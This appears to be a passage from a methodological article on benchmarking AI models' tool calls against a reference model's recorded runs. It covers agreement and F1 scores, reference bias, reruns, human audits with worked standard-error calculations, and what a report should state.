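| GPT-4o did not | 173 | 842 |

F1 is 2 × 510 / (2 × 510 + 475 + 173) = 0.61. This score would clearly indicate a fault in a copy of K2-0905, since the official service averages 84% against its own record, but for GPT-4o it only shows that the two models often decide differently when to use a tool.

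FLock-io defines precision as the share of the tested model's calls that "should have been triggered". That definition suits a copy of Kimi, which is supposed to do what Kimi does. Applied to GPT-4o, it counts all 475 differences from Kimi as mistakes. Some of them may be mistakes, but GPT-4o may also have been right to look something up that Kimi answered from memory, and the counts do not distinguish these cases.

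F1 would also be 0.61 if GPT-4o were the reference, because swapping the models exchanges the false positives and false negatives. The score therefore cannot be used to tell which model is better.

Resemblance to Kimi is not even a reliable sign that a model is Kimi. One vendor's copy of K2-0905, from Nebius, scored only 50.6% in Moonshot's test, less than GPT-4o in FLock-io's output. (Moonshot used twice as many requests, so the two figures are not exactly comparable.)

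### Choosing and rerunning the reference model

Sometimes an evaluator comparing models has no practical alternative to using one model's recorded calls as the reference. For example, a company may have new tools, no test environment that can check the results, and too little time to write solutions by hand. Some precautions make the scores easier to interpret.

The reference model should not compete against the others, because scoring it against its own tool calls gives it an automatic advantage. Pothuri and colleagues followed this rule when they left Claude Fable 5 out of GISAgentBench's comparison. Similarly, the US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) warns against judging a new medical test by a standard that includes the test's own results.

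The evaluator should also mark every tested model that shares a developer with the reference model or is known to have trained on its outputs, because excluding only the reference model may not be enough. In *League of LLMs* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025), eight models took turns writing questions and reference answers, and each model graded the others but never itself. In programming, the three OpenAI models still gave answers from their own family an average of 79.9 points out of 100, compared with 70.9 for answers from other families. The two DeepSeek models showed a difference of less than one point. Guo and colleagues note that OpenAI's models may have given better answers. If those answers were at least as good as the others, the 9-point gap is an upper estimate of favouritism.

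The evaluator should then rerun the reference model several times on all the tasks, with the settings planned for the other models. Its average agreement with its own record shows how much of the disagreement comes from chance. If this average is 70%, Model Y's agreement score of 65% in the earlier example is close to what the reference model achieves, while Model X's 52% is well below it. In the MCPEval study, reruns of GPT-4.1 would have shown whether GPT-4o's 80.2% was near the limit.

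This limit is approximate because a very consistent model can exceed it. Dividing the scores by the limit would raise Y to 93% and X to 75%, so Y would still rank above X, although X solves more tasks.

When the reference model solves a task with different calls on a rerun, the evaluator can also add those calls to the answer key as a valid alternative. These alternatives still come from one model, so they may not include the calls that other models tend to make.

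### Changing the reference model

Repeating the grading with a reference model from another family shows how much the ranking depends on the original choice of reference. The evaluator should publish every tested model's score against each reference. In this invented example, A1 and B1 are the reference models, and the letter in each name stands for the developer.

| Tested model | Agreement with A1 | Agreement with B1 |
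|---|---|---|
| A2 | 71% | 55% |
| B2 | 58% | 69% |
| C1 | 62% | 61% |
| D1 | 48% | 46% |
| Reference model, rerun | 80% | 78% |

A2 ranks first when A1 supplies the answers and third when B1 does, and B2 does the reverse, so the evaluator can't say which of the two is better. Averaging the columns would hide this disagreement by giving A2 63% and B2 63.5%. If the evaluator leaves out scores where the tested model and the reference share a developer, C1 leads in both columns.

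D1 is last with either reference, so the choice between A1 and B1 does not explain its position. D1 could still be a capable model that uses tools in an unusual way. If A1 and B1 both check every record before changing it and D1 does not, D1 will score badly against both. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that GPT-5 could be such a model, because all eight models they compared were closer to Claude than to GPT-5. So although a ranking that changes with the reference proves that the reference matters, a stable ranking may only mean that the references are alike.

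All the references should cover the same tasks. If the evaluator keeps only tasks that both reference models solved, the set becomes easier, and the report should give the number of tasks dropped.

No published study seems to have tested this with tool calls, but Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues ran a large experiment with text answers in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026). Some benchmarks rank models by having an LLM judge compare each model's answers with those of one fixed model, the anchor. The researchers tried 22 anchors on the same 750 questions and compared each resulting ranking with one based on every pair of models.

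With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.957 when Gemma 3 27B was the anchor. It was lowest, at 0.818, when the anchor was o3, the strongest model. The 22 models form 231 pairs, so the ranking with Gemma as the anchor had 5 pairs in the wrong order and the one with o3 had 21. The choice of anchor mattered about as much as the choice of judge.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend a mediocre anchor, because o3, as the anchor, beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 questions, and those questions gave no information about how the others compare. This advice does not apply to reference trajectories, because a tested model can beat an anchor, but a reference trajectory is correct by definition. A mediocre reference model would put more mistakes in the answer key. Their finding that the best available model is not automatically the best one to compare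 others with still applies.

### Correcting the scores with a human audit

None of these steps measures how often a mismatch is a real failure. To find out, experts have to read some of the runs and decide whether each did what the user asked. They should not know which model produced a run or whether it matched the reference.

Let *A* be a model's agreement score, *m* the share of its matching runs that experts judge correct, and *u* the share of its mismatching runs that they judge correct. The model's success rate is then

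success rate = A × m + (1 − A) × u

The table applies this to Models X and Y, which actually solve 95% and 80% of tasks. We assume that the experts are right and their samples reflect the true shares.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement score (*A*) | 52.3% | 65.2% |
| Matches judged correct (*m*) | 98.1% | 93.9% |
| Mismatches judged correct (*u*) | 91.6% | 54.0% |
| Corrected success rate | 95.0% | 80.0% |

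For X, the calculation is 0.523 × 0.981 + 0.477 × 0.916 = 0.95. For Y, it is 0.652 × 0.939 + 0.348 × 0.540 = 0.80. Most of X's mismatches were valid alternatives, while almost half of Y's were failures.

#### How many runs to check

If experts check 100 matches and 100 mismatches for each model, the standard error of the corrected rate is

√(A² × m(1 − m)/100 + (1 − A)² × u(1 − u)/100)

The standard error is 1.5 percentage points for X, 2.3 for Y, and 2.8 for the difference between them, so the 95% confidence interval for X's lead is roughly 10 to 20 points. An audit of 400 runs is enough to reverse the misleading ranking.

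However, the agreement scores contribute little to this result. If the evaluator ignored the reference and had experts grade 200 random runs from each model, the standard errors would be 1.5 points for X and 2.8 for Y. The reference saves almost no work for X, but it saves about 90 audits for Y because a mismatch is a more useful sign of failure for that model. An evaluator who can do a proper audit may therefore not need a reference.

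*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) suggests using human labels more efficiently by starting with a small pilot, such as ten examples of each type, and then collecting more of the type that contributes most to the uncertainty. The paper's method corrects an LLM judge and divides examples by the human verdict, but the same idea works here. For X, the best split of 200 audits would be about 70 matches and 130 mismatches. This lowers the standard error only from 1.50 to 1.44 points, so an equal split is good enough in this example.

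#### Why experts should check matches too

Checking only the mismatches would favor Y, because Y copies more of the reference's mistakes and those matches would count as correct without review. X would score 96% and Y 84%, which is one point too high for X and four points too high for Y.

The FDA advises against the same shortcut for medical tests. When a new test disagrees with an older one, researchers sometimes use a third test to settle the disagreements but leave the agreements unchecked. The FDA knows of no valid way to estimate accuracy from the disagreements alone, since two tests can agree and both be wrong. It recommends checking at least some of the agreements against the best available standard. *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* proposes a method for calculating confidence intervals when researchers check all the disagreements and a random sample of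 the agreements.

#### Why each model needs its own audit

Auditing only one model and applying the results to the others would save time but cannot correct the ranking. If *m* and *u* are the same for every model and matches are more often correct than mismatches, the model with the higher agreement score always gets the higher corrected rate. With Y's audit results, X would get 75% and Y 80%. With X's results, X would get 95.0% and Y 95.8%. Y ranks higher both times, even though X is 15 points better.

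*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this with an LLM judge. On biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind (95% confidence interval: 19 to 49 points).

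The shared correction failed because the judge was much worse at grading Gemma. Fiedler measures a judge's quality with Youden's *J*:

J = share of correct answers accepted + share of wrong answers rejected − 1

*J* is 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness and 1 for a perfect judge. Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Strict matching, treated as a judge, has a similar gap in the X and Y example. It rejects 80% of each model's failures but accepts only 54% of X's successes, compared with 76.5% of Y's. Its *J* is therefore 0.34 for X and 0.57 for Y.

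In Fiedler's biology test, separate human labels for each model removed the confident wrong answer but still didn't give the right order. The same correction now put Gemma 0.2 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. Another method, PPI++, which starts from the human labels and uses the judge's verdicts only to refine the estimate, got the order right but put Gemma 14 to 15 points ahead instead of 4.8. Fiedler recommends weakening the conclusion when *J* is low or differs clearly between models. The simple audit formula above is less fragile because it does not divide by *J*, but it still depends on a random sample of runs and on the experts' judgement. Experts sometimes disagree, as they did in Ma and colleagues' study, so some errors will remain however many runs they check.

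### What to report

A report should make clear that an agreement score measures similarity. When a medical test has no reliable standard for comparison, the FDA recommends using the term "percent agreement" instead of terms that imply accuracy. It also recommends reporting the full table of counts, with confidence intervals, and stating exactly how the percentages were calculated.

GPT-4o's comparison with Kimi shows why the last point matters. Both models called a tool on 510 of the same requests. That is 74.7% of the 683 requests where Kimi called a tool (95% confidence interval 71.3% to 77.8%), but 51.8% of the 985 where GPT-4o did. "GPT-4o agreed with Kimi on tool calls" could mean either percentage.

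For a comparison of trajectories, readers need at least the following:

- the reference model's name, version and settings, and the software it ran in
- how the evaluator confirmed that its runs were correct, and how many tasks the evaluator rewrote or dropped
- the matching rule, including how it treats extra calls and calls without a partner
- the reference model's agreement with its own record
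- each tested model's score against each reference, with models from the reference's family marked
- the audit results for each model, with the number of runs checked and a confidence interval

A summary of an unaudited comparison of X and Y on 676 tasks could then read as follows. The rerun figure is invented.

> Model X made the same tool calls as a stored run of the reference model on 354 of 676 tasks (52%, 95% confidence interval 49–56%). Model Y did so on 441 (65%, 62–69%). The reference model matched its own stored run on 70% of tasks when we ran it again. These figures measure similarity to the reference model. We did not check how many of the runs that didn't match were also correct.

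The table lists conclusions that such a comparison does not support on its own.

| Claim | Why agreement is not enough |
|---|---|
| Model X completes 52% of the tasks. | Runs that differ from the reference can be correct, and runs that match it can be wrong. |
| Model Y is better at using tools than Model X. | Y may only share more of the reference model's habits. |
| No tested model is as good as the reference model. | The stored run gets full marks by definition, and a model earns nothing for solving a task that the reference failed. |
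| Training improved a model's use of tools. | The model may have learned the reference model's habits without solving more tasks. |
| A model was trained on the reference model's outputs. | Competent models often make the same calls, especially when a task leaves little choice. |
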